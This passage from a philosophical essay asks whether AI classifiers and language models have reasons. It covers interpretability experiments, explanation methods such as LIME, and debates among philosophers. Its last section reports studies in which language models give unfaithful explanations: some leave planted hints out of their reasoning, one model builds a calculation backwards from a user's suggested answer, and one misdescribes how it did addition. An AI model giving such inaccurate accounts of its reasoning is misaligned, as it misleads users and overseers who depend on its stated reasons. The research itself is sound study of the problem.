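Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are a biased sample of successes. Even the graphs for these cases can have gaps. In the French version of the antonym prompt, an important link between the antonym units and "large" seems to run through the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between words. The graphs don't trace that mechanism. So the experiments show that some processing in a language model has this structure, but not that most of it does.

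One of their other experiments does give a success rate. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often has units active for a possible final word before it begins the second line. The researchers activated units for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. But they found units for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They can't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or their method failed to detect one.

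The model also uses several mechanisms at once to reach an answer. It gets to "Austin" both through a representation of Texas and by a shortcut, and it adds numbers by combining a rough estimate with a memorised last digit. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this parallel use of very different mechanisms as a way in which such models diverge from human thought. The parallel mechanisms also make it hard to identify a single reason for an output. If the shortcut would have produced "Austin" by itself, the Texas representation was at most one of two sufficient routes. This doesn't rule out the representation as a reason, because people can also believe something for two reasons.

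Colin Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that human language relies on formats richer than a linear one, while transformers support at best a linear format. This objection is about the architecture, so it would apply even if every graph were complete. If Klein is right, a language model could produce grammatical sentences without representing them as people do. The antonym experiments don't refute him, because an operation, a word and a language can fill three slots without any being nested inside another. A harder test would use nested phrases, such as "the opposite of the opposite of small", and check whether intervening on the inner phrase changes the outer one correctly.

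Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people. They cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, who altered images very slightly so that an image classifier got them wrong, and then trained a new network on the altered images with the wrong labels. To a person, an altered picture of a dog with the label "cat" is a mislabelled dog. Yet the new network classified ordinary images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

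A melanoma classifier might likewise depend on a pattern that no dermatologist could name. Its representations could still have structure, because an unfamiliar part could recombine with others. But that structure would be hard to detect, since tests of recombination usually begin with researchers labelling the parts. A component that matches a known medical sign, like the one for regular borders in the skin-lesion classifier mentioned earlier, might then account for only a small part of the classification.

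### How networks score

How strictly to define concepts is partly a choice. Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on Shea's later book about concepts, notes that a person who thinks about lavender can draw on its smell, its look and the movements of picking it. Language models lack such sensory and motor systems, so she concludes that they don't have concepts in Shea's full sense. She leaves open whether they can reason abstractly. Shea replies in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* that one could define concepts that strictly, or could require only a capacity for general-purpose combination. The looser definition suits the dispute about reasons better, because conceptualists ask for states that recombine and support inferences, and sensory information such as the smell of lavender has little to do with either.

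| Test | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination | Not shown. A fixed set of labels leaves little room to express new combinations. | Passed in selected cases, such as swapping states, words, operations and languages. Some swaps needed unnaturally strong activations. |
| Reuse | Partly passed. Edges and shapes can serve many labels, but all within one task. | Passed in selected cases, across languages and number formats. Only 10 of 27 multilingual units were influential in all three languages. |
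| Role in inference | Weak. Intermediate states affect the verdict, but few can lead to any other conclusion. | Passed in some cases, including sums used as intermediate steps. Shortcuts often run alongside. |
| Non-content-specific steps | Mostly failed, on Shea's reading of the evidence. | Mixed. Some operations apply to many contents, while many steps are memorised associations. |

The low ratings for image classifiers are partly due to a lack of suitable tests. One could show the lesion model a photograph of two moles, one with an irregular border and the other with uneven colour, and then a second photograph with those properties swapped. If the model's activations represented only the presence of both properties, they would be the same for both photographs. To represent the difference, the network would have to connect each property with the right mole, which is a simple case of what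 Evans had in mind. Shea notes that some networks do learn to pick out separate objects in an image, but a classifier trained to give one verdict on one mole would not need to.

On the present evidence, a conceptualist can deny with some confidence that the lesion model has concepts. She would find it harder to deny this of a language model that read a written description of the mole, since "irregular" might be a part of its representation that it could also apply to coastlines. She could still deny that either model has reasons, because McDowell's argument also requires someone who can step back and assess those reasons.

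## Do explanations of a model's output state reasons the model had?

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), which develops ways to explain the outputs of machine-learning models to people, often talk as if their tools revealed a model's reasons. If neither the lesion model nor a language model has reasons, the tools must reveal something else. Eva Schmidt, whose argument about exercising concepts came up earlier, thinks this way of talking can be correct, and she and three co-authors defend it with an example about hiring.

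### Herbert and April

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary human resources manager, Herbert, who is filling an important management position with the help of a program that ranks applicants. He has read the ten best applications and puts April, a Black woman, in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a foreign language and some work abroad. The program leaves her out of its top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, and a trustworthy watchdog has accredited the program. He can't tell whether the program is biased against Black women or its ranking reflects something he missed, for example that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs.

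Baum and colleagues use the example to discuss responsibility. They hold that a person is responsible for what she does only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the relevant description. Someone who turns on a light and electrocutes her neighbour through an unforeseeable chain of events is not directly responsible for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert follows a biased recommendation that he has good grounds to trust, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. He could ignore the program whenever its recommendation differs from his own judgment, but then the company might as well not use it.

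Baum and colleagues argue that he needs a reason explanation, which would give him the program's motivating reasons. They define these functionally, as information that plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not the program is aware of it. They acknowledge that this is a looser use of the term than usual, and say it doesn't commit them to the view that the program reasons in any demanding sense. The information can also be false. If somebody entered April's work history incorrectly, her lack of experience could be the program's motivating reason for rejecting her, just as Desdemona's infidelity was Othello's for killing her.

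With such an explanation, Herbert could work out why he and the program disagree. They have a disagreement of fact if they have different information or think different things probable. For example, Herbert may have misremembered how long April worked abroad, which he can check. In a disagreement of relation, they have the same information but use it differently. They may give a fact different weights, disagree about whether it counts for or against the conclusion, or disagree about whether it cancels the support another fact gives.

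In a more complicated version of the case, Yale accepted April after her mother bribed the school, and both Herbert and the program have this information. Both treat the bribe as a disabler, a fact that cancels the support of another fact, so they stop counting the degree in April's favour. The program also counts the bribe against her, as a sign that she lacks moral integrity. Herbert, who has low moral standards himself, counts it *for* her, since it suggests a rich, well-connected family that could be useful to the company. Once Herbert sees how the program used the bribe, he can make an informed decision. He may conclude that the program fails to account for the value of connections, or he may decide to hire somebody who got into a good university honestly.

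### What a counterfactual leaves out

Some researchers prefer counterfactual explanations, such as "If April's mother had not bribed the school, the program would have recommended April." Baum and colleagues object that Herbert can't learn from this whether the bribe was a reason against April, a disabler or both. He needs to know because he agrees with the program about one of these roles and disagrees about the other.

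An invented calculation supports them. Let Y be 1 if an applicant studied at Yale, and let B be 1 if a parent bribed the school; each is 0 otherwise. Three programs recommend anyone whose score is at least 1, but they use the bribe differently.

| Role of the bribe | Score | Yale and bribe (April) | Yale, no bribe | Bribe, no Yale | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason against | 2Y − 3B | −1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
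| Disabler | 2Y(1 − B) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2Y(1 − B) − B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

All three programs reject April, and the same counterfactual is true of each: without the bribe, it would have recommended her. The programs differ over an applicant who has no degree even though a parent paid the bribe. The program that uses the bribe only as a disabler gives this applicant the same score as someone with neither a degree nor a bribe, while the other two give a lower score. Further counterfactuals can therefore distinguish the bribe's possible roles, and the problem is only that Herbert received a single one. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that he would have to do extra work.

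The table also supports their functional definition, because a pattern in how the scores change makes the bribe a disabler, and one can describe this pattern without mentioning awareness. Their reason explanations would also have to include the strength of each reason. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* calculates strengths for neurons, but Herbert needs strengths for facts about April.

### A simpler model in place of the real one

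It may be difficult to find out what role a piece of information plays in a neural network. Baum and colleagues mention three possible obstacles. The network may have no reasoning process, the process may be spread over so many neurons that nobody can access it, or it may be too complicated or too foreign for people to understand. They suggest building a simpler system that gives roughly the same recommendations for similar inputs, and to which we can properly attribute reasons. Those reasons would then explain the original system's output.

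Their example of a method along these lines is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. To explain why a classifier called a photograph a wolf, LIME makes many copies of the photograph with different patches blanked out and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then looks for a simple model g that makes

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

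as small as possible. Here f(z) is the classifier's score for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's score, π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original photograph, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The simple model usually just gives each patch a weight and adds up the weights. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation.

In the best-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, deliberately using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They therefore knew that the classifier relied on the snow, and LIME correctly picked out the snow in the background.

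LIME would do less well with April. For the program that uses the bribe in both ways, the best simple model gives the degree a weight of +1 and the bribe a weight of −2 if all four combinations in the table count equally. Herbert would read that the degree counted in April's favour, although her score is −1 with or without it. Giving more weight to cases close to April's makes this error smaller but doesn't remove it, because a model that only adds up fixed weights can't represent a disabler. The simpler system that Baum and colleagues want would have to be richer than LIME's, and they mention graph-based theories of reasons as a possible starting point.

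Such a system might match the program's recommendations perfectly for applicants like April and still reach them by a different route. Baum and colleagues insist that a reason explanation refer only to information that actually contributed to the output, not to confabulations. They also say that if a system has no reasoning process, we can still explain it well enough from the outside by interpreting its behaviour. These two statements are consistent only if "contributed" means that changing the information in the input would have changed the output. It would then be irrelevant whether anything inside the network *represents* the bribe.

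This works reasonably well for Herbert's program, which receives entries such as "six years' experience" that already mean something to the people who filled in the forms. But the lesion model receives only pixel colours, and no pixel means that a border is irregular. Suppose the model prints "malignant" for the smooth mole with a hair across it, and its motivating reason was that the border is irregular. This false information wasn't in the input, so something inside the model must have represented it. The functional definition therefore needs representations with content when the input is an image, even though Baum and colleagues didn't need them in their own example.

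*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that approximations like LIME's work more like scientific models than like everyday explanations. A scientific model can predict something well within a certain range even if its parts don't correspond to the parts of that thing. The paper adds that everyday answers to why-questions are contrastive, selective and socially interactive. Herbert wants to know why the program preferred the third applicant to April, he wants the two or three points that mattered, and he will probably have further questions. LIME's list of weights may be selective, but it is neither contrastive nor interactive.

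### Predicting a program by its beliefs

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) is less worried about whether an explanation matches a network's inner workings. Explainable AI methods often give up completeness, and sometimes accuracy about how the network computes its output, so that people can understand the result. Zerilli thinks this is broadly the right approach for assessing whether a decision is justified, though critics see it as a defect.

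He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what something will do. We could in principle predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its code, but it is far easier to suppose that the program wants to win, knows the rules, and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. It ignores nearly all the detail, but it can narrow 20 or 30 legal moves down to about four.

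Zerilli takes the same stance towards a network that scores prisoners who are up for parole. Its "beliefs" include the information it receives about a prisoner and the generalisations it acquired in training. He invents some crude examples, such as that someone over 21 whose offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is a high risk, and that a prisoner who behaved well is a low risk. Anyone who knows these rules can predict that the network will give a low score to a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 for seriousness. The network's "desire" is simply to assign scores in the way it was trained to. Zerilli claims only that something in our account of the network plays the part that beliefs and desires play in our account of a person, not that the network literally has beliefs and desires.

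On his view, an explanation of this kind is often sufficient for assessing a decision if it is brief enough for the person affected to understand and predicts the system's outputs, including those for new inputs, significantly better than chance. Prediction matters because knowing why something happened involves knowing which factors would lead to the same result if events were replayed. The explanation of the wolf classifier meets both conditions. The classifier "believes" that snow indicates a wolf, and this picture contains snow. Anyone who knows about wolves can see that this is a bad reason.

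Zerilli also argues from parity between humans and machines. When a city council bans tall buildings, people assess the decision by the two or three considerations that influenced most of the members, without examining the councillors' brains. A brain is at least as hard to understand as a neural network, so the same kind of explanation should normally be enough for a machine that does a human's job.

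Zerilli's conclusion is more limited than the claim that a model has reasons, because a short explanation could be all we need to assess a decision even if it described nothing in the model. In one case he discusses, a parole program receives prisoners' ages and criminal histories but not their race, and an explanation cites race because it is correlated with both. Zerilli concedes that this explanation is misleading but thinks it is still valuable if it predicts the scores. It would be valuable as a warning, but it would misstate the program's motivating reason and mislead engineers, who would look for a column of data that doesn't exist.

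Some of his evidence for the power of simple explanations is also weaker than he suggests. Dressel and Farid found that a rule using only an offender's age and number of previous convictions predicted *reoffending* about as accurately as a risk assessment tool with 137 variables. He says they found the tool itself to be predictable from those two variables, but similar accuracy doesn't mean that the rule predicts the tool's scores. Two programs that each classify 65% of people correctly can disagree about as many as 70% of them.

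The same problem can arise with the lesion model. If doctors in a clinic put a ruler next to every mole with an irregular border and no others, then "it believes that irregular borders indicate cancer" and "it believes that rulers indicate cancer" predict the same outputs for that clinic's photographs. Only photographs that break this pattern can show which is right. Zerilli does require an explanation to predict outputs for new inputs, but to be sure of meeting that requirement here, researchers would have to remove the ruler from some photographs and check whether the model's output changes.

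### When the short explanation is too short

Zerilli accepts that we sometimes have to look more closely at how a system works. Engineers have to when they repair faults, and everyone has to when the short explanation doesn't predict well. He also suggests, more tentatively, that some systems are so simple that what they do hardly counts as making a decision, and that we should expect a deeper explanation the less a system's behavior resembles decision-making.

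Surprising correlations are a more important case. A program may find that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover than other pneumonia patients. A doctor who knows only that the program counts asthma as a good sign can't tell what to do with its advice. The likely explanation is that hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively. Once she knows this, she can see that giving them less care would be dangerous. Some correlations have no known explanation, and for these even a detailed account of the program may not settle whether its recommendation was justified. Similarly, knowing that the lesion model relies on the ruler doesn't help a doctor who knows nothing about the clinic's habits.

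### Graff's two objections

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to both papers. He divides philosophical accounts of reason explanations into a causal or dispositional family and an interpretative one, and argues that explainable AI fits neither. The division is related to an older dispute over whether reasons are causes. *Levels and kinds of explanation* notes that Donald Davidson thought they were, while Elizabeth Anscombe and the early Dennett did not.

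On a causal or dispositional account, someone's reason for an action depends on states that cause the action or dispose her to perform it. Graff objects that motivating reasons involve normative attitudes, and that it is unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could ground them. A dermatologist who judges that a mole is malignant because of its irregular border takes the border to *count towards* this verdict, and her attitude affects much else that she does. She mentions the border when a colleague asks about the mole, gives it less weight if she learns that a scar runs through it, and corrects a student who overlooks it. The lesion model only has a disposition to print "malignant" more often when the border direction is active.

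Interpretative accounts hold that a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective, rather than identifying a state of this kind. Graff thinks that anyone who gives such an explanation must therefore be able to answer further normative questions about the decision-maker accurately, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Suppose the explainer tells Herbert that the program rejected April because people like her soon leave. If he asks why that is bad, the explainer can say that the company wants its managers to stay. But this is the company's concern, and nothing in LIME's list of weights indicates that the program shares it.

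The argument in *Levels and kinds of explanation* could strengthen this objection. Suppose a man raises his hand because he wants to ask a question. The paper argues that even if his desire caused his hand to go up, the explanation doesn't work *by* naming a cause, since people who ask for his reason aren't interested in causes. If so, an experiment showing that the ruler direction caused a verdict gives only a causal explanation. That supports Graff's view that causal explanation is a better category for the outputs of XAI. But it doesn't prove that the model had no reason, because a cause could also be a reason when considered in another way.

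Freitag, in *Reasons and 'because'*, distinguishes an explanatory use of "because" from a reason-giving use, in which a speaker expresses a belief of her own instead of describing it. A dermatologist who says "because the border is irregular" may be expressing her belief about the border. When LIME highlights the snow in an image, it expresses no belief about snow, and it is a separate tool from the classifier anyway. But its explanation could still report the classifier's reason, if the classifier had one, just as we report Othello's beliefs without expressing them when we explain why he killed Desdemona.

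Other researchers agree with Graff in part. *Artificial intelligence explainability* holds that XAI methods provide descriptive, causal and logical explanations but not normative ones, which offer good reasons for a decision. This claim is weaker than Graff's, and Baum and colleagues can accept it because they look for a program's motivating reasons, which may be bad. Logins (2025), in the conference talk *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, proposes to improve XAI by shifting its focus from causal explanation to explanation by reasons. This assumes the shift is possible, which Graff would deny for present methods. The dispute also affects people like Lucie, the mortgage applicant. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, warns that the considerations in favour of a right to explanation often require information about reasons, which may be difficult or impossible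 to get from an automated system. If Graff is right, it is impossible, because the system has no reasons.

### What a scoring sheet counts in someone's favour

Much of this depends on whether a functional role is enough for a system to treat a fact as favouring an output. Herbert's company could replace the program with a printed sheet that gives two points for a degree from a famous university, one for a foreign language, and none for the degree if the applicant's parents paid a bribe. On the functional definition, the sheet's rules give the degree the role of a reason and the bribe the role of a disabler. Herbert can disagree with the sheet about a relation by thinking that languages deserve more points, and he can resolve the disagreement without supposing that the sheet has attitudes.

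The committee members who wrote the sheet took degrees to count in an applicant's favour, so the reasons are theirs and not the sheet's. With a trained network, the engineers chose the training data and the target, and the people whose past decisions are in the data had reasons for them, but none of these people chose the weight that the network gives to April's degree. So we have to say either that the network treats the degree as a point in her favour or that nobody does and the degree merely raises her score. The functional definition supports the first answer. But it would support the same answer if a committee had written the weights, even though we would then attribute the attitude to the committee. This suggests that the functional role alone doesn't determine whose attitude it is, or whether there is one.

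"A certain role" is also too vague. Suppose a programming error makes the system record 256 months of experience as 0, so an applicant with 256 months gets a low rank. The number played a role in determining the output, but it would be strange to say that the system treats long experience as a drawback. The definition could exclude this case by requiring that the information affect the output systematically over many cases and combine with other information as reasons do. The table about the bribe shows what this might look like. With that change, the functional account captures the structure of favouring, which includes its direction, its strength and what can cancel it. It still doesn't address Graff's question of whether the system takes that structure to be *correct*.

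Herbert doesn't need that for most purposes. He wants to know what information raised or lowered April's rank and by how much, and he can judge for himself whether it should have. An accurate causal explanation of these effects would be as useful to him as a reason explanation. Baum and colleagues' practical argument therefore still holds even if Graff is right about reasons.

But it has a gap, which Graff's point about concerns brings out. Suppose the engineers trained the program to predict how long a new manager will stay, while Herbert wants the manager who will do the job best. The program's information about April could match Herbert's, and it could be right that her strengths count against a long stay. The disagreement would be about what the ranking is for. If Herbert thinks of the program as a colleague with reasons, he will naturally assume that it is trying to answer the same question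 as he is. Zerilli says we can always safely assume that such a system aims to give effect to its beliefs, because it has no ulterior motives. That doesn't help someone who is mistaken about what the system predicts. An explanation for Herbert should therefore include the training target, whatever we call the rest of it.

### Holding oneself to a stated reason

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Uwe Peters attacks the parity argument, which some researchers make, that human decisions are as opaque as those of AI systems, and that since we accept simplified, reason-giving explanations from people, we should accept them from AI systems too. He replies that the argument overlooks people's tendency to regulate themselves after giving a reason, so that what they do fits what they said. For example, if a judge explains that she was lenient because the offender showed remorse, her colleagues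 will expect her to be lenient with the next remorseful offender, and she will probably feel some pressure to be consistent. We can therefore learn something about her future decisions from her statement, even if it did not accurately describe her thinking at the time. LIME's explanation about the snow does not lead the wolf classifier to regulate its later outputs in this way.

A classifier with fixed weights will give the same output for the same picture tomorrow, while the judge may not decide the same way twice. Supporters of parity could therefore answer that the classifier doesn't need to regulate itself. But being consistent with its past outputs doesn't make it consistent with the explanation. If LIME's explanation is wrong, it will still be wrong tomorrow, whereas a judge who misdescribed her motives can begin to act on the reason she gave. That still wouldn't make her explanation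 true of her earlier decision. So self-regulation is a good reason to trust people's stated reasons as a guide to what they will do, but it doesn't show that they had those reasons when they decided.

The objection doesn't mean that opacity rules out trust. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) responds to the worry that scientists who rely on an opaque AI system can't guarantee that it used only the relevant features of its input. He points out that scientists who classify things themselves can't guarantee this either, because irrelevant features may influence them unconsciously, yet we can have rational grounds for trusting their classifications. His argument is compatible with the objection, because people and machines may both be opaque, and people may still do something with their reasons that present XAI tools don't.

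### Do systems that work well have reasons?

Schmidt and Baum have since gone further than the loose, functional way of talking. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by appeal to its practical reasons and its reasoning. They start from the premise that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. Remarks in the paper about Herbert suggest one way to continue from there:

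1. We use AI systems because they work well for us.
2. A hiring program that works well recommends candidates whom the facts favour, and does so in such a wide range of situations that this can't be luck.
3. So the program responds to facts that are normative reasons for its recommendations.
4. If a system gives an output in response to a fact that favours it, that fact is the system's motivating reason.
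5. So a hiring program that works well has motivating reasons.

Line 3 is plausible if we are careful about which facts it refers to. In the clinic where doctors measure the moles that worry them, the lesion model may work well by responding to rulers, which a doctor wouldn't expect it to use as evidence. Line 4 restates the functional definition, and success adds little support for it. A pocket calculator works better than any hiring program, but few people think it has a reason for printing 12 when someone enters 7 + 5. A defender could reply that the calculator follows rules its makers wrote down, while the hiring program learned what to respond to. This is close to Dretske's distinction between the thermostat and the bird, so the argument would then depend on learning as well as success.

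Another difficulty is that practical reasons are reasons for *actions*, and current AI systems may be unable to act. The introduction to *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025), an interview, gives the example of a fragile glass, which breaks whenever something strikes it. A person, by contrast, can usually either exercise her abilities or hold back. The introduction calls it plausible that current AI systems lack such two-way powers. If acting requires them, a program that prints a recommendation isn't acting, so it can't have practical reasons for printing it.

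This would be less of a problem for judgements. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain can't help believing that it is raining, but she believes it for a reason. So the fact that the lesion model can't do anything except print its verdict doesn't show that the verdict had no reason behind it.

### Does it matter that the system is a classifier?

Graff's article is about reasons for classifications, but his 2026 doctoral dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, makes the claim about AI systems in general. One of his two objections carries over to the general claim better than the other.

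The objection about normative attitudes is strongest against a classifier, which has almost no dispositions apart from the one that produces its label. A language model that had read a description of the mole could mention the border when asked, give it less weight after learning about the scar, and correct the student. On a dispositional view, dispositions like these would make it reasonable to attribute the attitude to the model. Graff could reply that they are only dispositions to produce text, but he would then need to explain what else the attitude consists in, and the dermatologist's attitude also shows largely in what she says.

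Graff probably would not blame the structure of neural networks. His dissertation develops a formal model of moral reasoning in which reasons are the premises of default rules, which are rules of inference that allow exceptions. The premises and rules have numerical values, so the model can add up reasons. He uses the model's similarity to a neural network to sketch how the usual training methods could set these values. He also thinks that machines may be able to respond to morally relevant features in limited domains without having moral reasons. On his view, a system can process information in the pattern that reasons require without having the reasons.

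He bases this on a Wittgenstein-inspired view that existing AI systems, and any we can expect in the foreseeable future, lack moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life". This argument doesn't depend on the system being a classifier. But it is about moral reasons, and it is harder to see why a reason for a diagnosis should depend on sharing a human way of life. A doctor may have to know what it is like to be ill and frightened to appreciate a reason for breaking bad news gently, but it isn't obvious that she has to know this to see that an irregular border counts towards melanoma.

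The objection from interpretative accounts also weakens as systems become less like classifiers, though more gradually. If a chess program moves its knight to protect its queen, we can explain that this matters because losing the queen would make it harder to win. The explanation ends there, whereas a human player could also tell us why she wants to win. A language model can produce an answer to every further question, including what it cares about. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and a model trained on human writing could give the usual human answers whether or not they are true of it.

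## When a language model justifies its answer, do its representations stand behind what it says?

A language model that reads a description of a mole can answer "malignant" and add "because the border is irregular". It has learned from many human explanations, so it might well say this even if the border had nothing to do with its answer. To check whether the model answered for the reason it gave, we first have to decide what it means to base an answer on a reason. Philosophers give three main accounts of this, and researchers would need to look for different evidence under each.

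### Three accounts of basing

On causal accounts, a person bases a belief on a reason if having that reason causes or sustains the belief. On counterfactual accounts, she bases it on the reason if she would not hold the belief without it. Doxastic accounts require her to also believe that the reason is a good one for what she believes.

Keith Lehrer, who invented Mr Truetemp, also has an example on which causal and doxastic accounts disagree. A tarot reading convinces a lawyer that his client did not commit a murder. The reading prompts him to look at the evidence again, and he finds a complicated argument that proves the client innocent. He sees that the argument is sound, but the case is so upsetting that only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. On a doxastic account he can still base his belief on the argument, whereas on a causal account he bases it on the cards, even though he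 has a good argument available.

Counterfactual accounts have trouble with people who have more than one sufficient reason for a belief. If a dermatologist would diagnose melanoma from the biopsy alone or from the mole's appearance alone, she would keep her belief after losing either reason, although she may base it on both. A defender can instead ask whether she would keep the belief if she lost both.

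Causal accounts have to deal with deviant causal chains, in which a reason causes a belief in the wrong way. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills hot tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia is a cause of his belief that his leg hurts, but not what he bases it on. Causal theorists therefore add that the reason must cause the belief "in the right way", but they haven't agreed on what that way is.

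If we treat the model's answer as if it were a belief, a causal account requires that a representation of the irregular border helped to produce the word "malignant". The sentence beginning with "because" can't have helped, since the model wrote it afterwards. The representation must also have caused the answer in the right way. Suppose the phrase "irregular border" leads the model to represent the text as an exam question, and the answer to exam questions about moles is usually "malignant". The border would then have caused the answer in much the same way as Sylvia caused the belief about the leg. To rule this out, researchers could hold the exam representation fixed and test whether changing the border representation still changes the answer.

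A counterfactual account requires that suppressing the border representation would change the answer, or would change it once researchers had blocked any other route that could produce the answer by itself. The requirements of a doxastic account are harder to state. Writing "because the border is irregular" can't be enough for taking the border to be a good reason, since every justification would then make itself true. The account therefore needs some sign that the model already took the border to support its answer when it answered, and nobody has a settled test for that.

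Researchers could also use two runs to test where the explanation comes from. In one, they would suppress the border representation while the model produces its verdict. In the other, they would leave the original verdict in the text and suppress the representation only while the model writes its explanation.

| Does the verdict change? | Does the explanation change? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
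| Yes | Yes | The border representation stands behind both. |
| Yes | No | The verdict depends on the border, but the explanation comes from somewhere else, such as general knowledge about moles. |
| No | Yes | The model mentions the border because it represents it, but the verdict has another source, or a second sufficient one. |
| No | No | Neither depends on this representation. |

A model can therefore give a true explanation by luck. If the verdict depends on the border, but the model would have mentioned borders whatever it had relied on, the explanation is correct, but we learn no more about this verdict from it than we would from a textbook.

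### Planted hints and schoolbook addition

The simplest experiments change only the prompt, not the network. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the new question, and they wrote explanations supporting that choice. The researchers checked 426 explanations for such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

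Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, also often leave out what influenced their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. They then looked at the cases in which the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left the hint out was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

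These results are for models from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The results also don't rule out that the considerations the models mentioned influenced their answers. A model may have given some weight to a chemical argument but switched its answer only because the professor's view was added. In that case, its written reasoning still misleads readers about what the answer depends on, because it wrongly presents the argument as sufficient.

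Lindsey and colleagues graphed the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it solved a problem whose answer depends on the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute. They told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, it had found the 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4, so the reason it gave for the answer depended on the answer itself. When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead, the graph showed the model computing the root, so the written step matched the computation.

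They also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as schools teach. It had actually combined a rough estimate of the sum with a memorised last digit. The model had presumably learned to describe addition from people's descriptions and to do addition by predicting the results of sums, and nothing in its training required its description to match its method. On a causal account, carrying the 1 was not part of the model's basis for answering 95, although the procedure it described does prove that 95 is correct.

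### Which states can a model report?

Although a model's descriptions of its own processing can be badly wrong, there is evidence that they sometimes depend on its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey added the representation of a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected, so its correct reports can't all have been guesses.

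Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, try to identify the internal states on which a model's reports depend. Their main subject is Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer of the network they calculate how a small change in the activations h would affect the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

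J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h.

Multiplying J by the table that the model uses to turn its final activations into words gives one direction for each word, or piece of a word, in its vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. The averaging is meant to separate what the model could say if the occasion arose from what it is about to say in one particular text. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. They call the activations built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

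In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the "Soccer" direction was strongly active. They then swapped the activity along that direction with the activity along "Rugby". If the two values were 3 and 0.5, for example, they would become 0.5 and 3, while everything at right angles to the two directions stayed the same. The model now said it had thought of rugby. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, explains that if the J-space had only recorded a choice made elsewhere, as a scoreboard records points, the model would still have said soccer.

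The word directions were chosen for their effect on words, so it is unsurprising that they affect the model's answers. It is more interesting to compare them with the rest of what the model represents about a concept. The researchers extracted a fuller representation of each concept from the model's activations when someone asked about it, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. When they repeated the swap with changes of equal size, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials with the original word directions, 59% with the part inside the J-space, and 5% with the remainder. The remainder's effect disappeared when they prevented it from reactivating the word directions in later layers.

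They also ran a version of the injection test. When they started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", although nobody had injected anything. "Elephant" was also active in the J-space while the model was reading the question. When the researchers injected "lightning" at that stage, the model reported lightning, and only where its reply was supposed to name the thought. The same happened with most of the other concepts they tried. If the reply always began with the claim of detection, as seems likely from the design, these results show that the model can name what is in its J-space, but not that it can tell whether somebody put it there. The report of an elephant was false as an answer to the question, but it still depended on an internal state.

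### Reportable states that do some work

A state that a model can report might influence nothing except the report. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues used questions with an unstated intermediate step. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the model answered 6.

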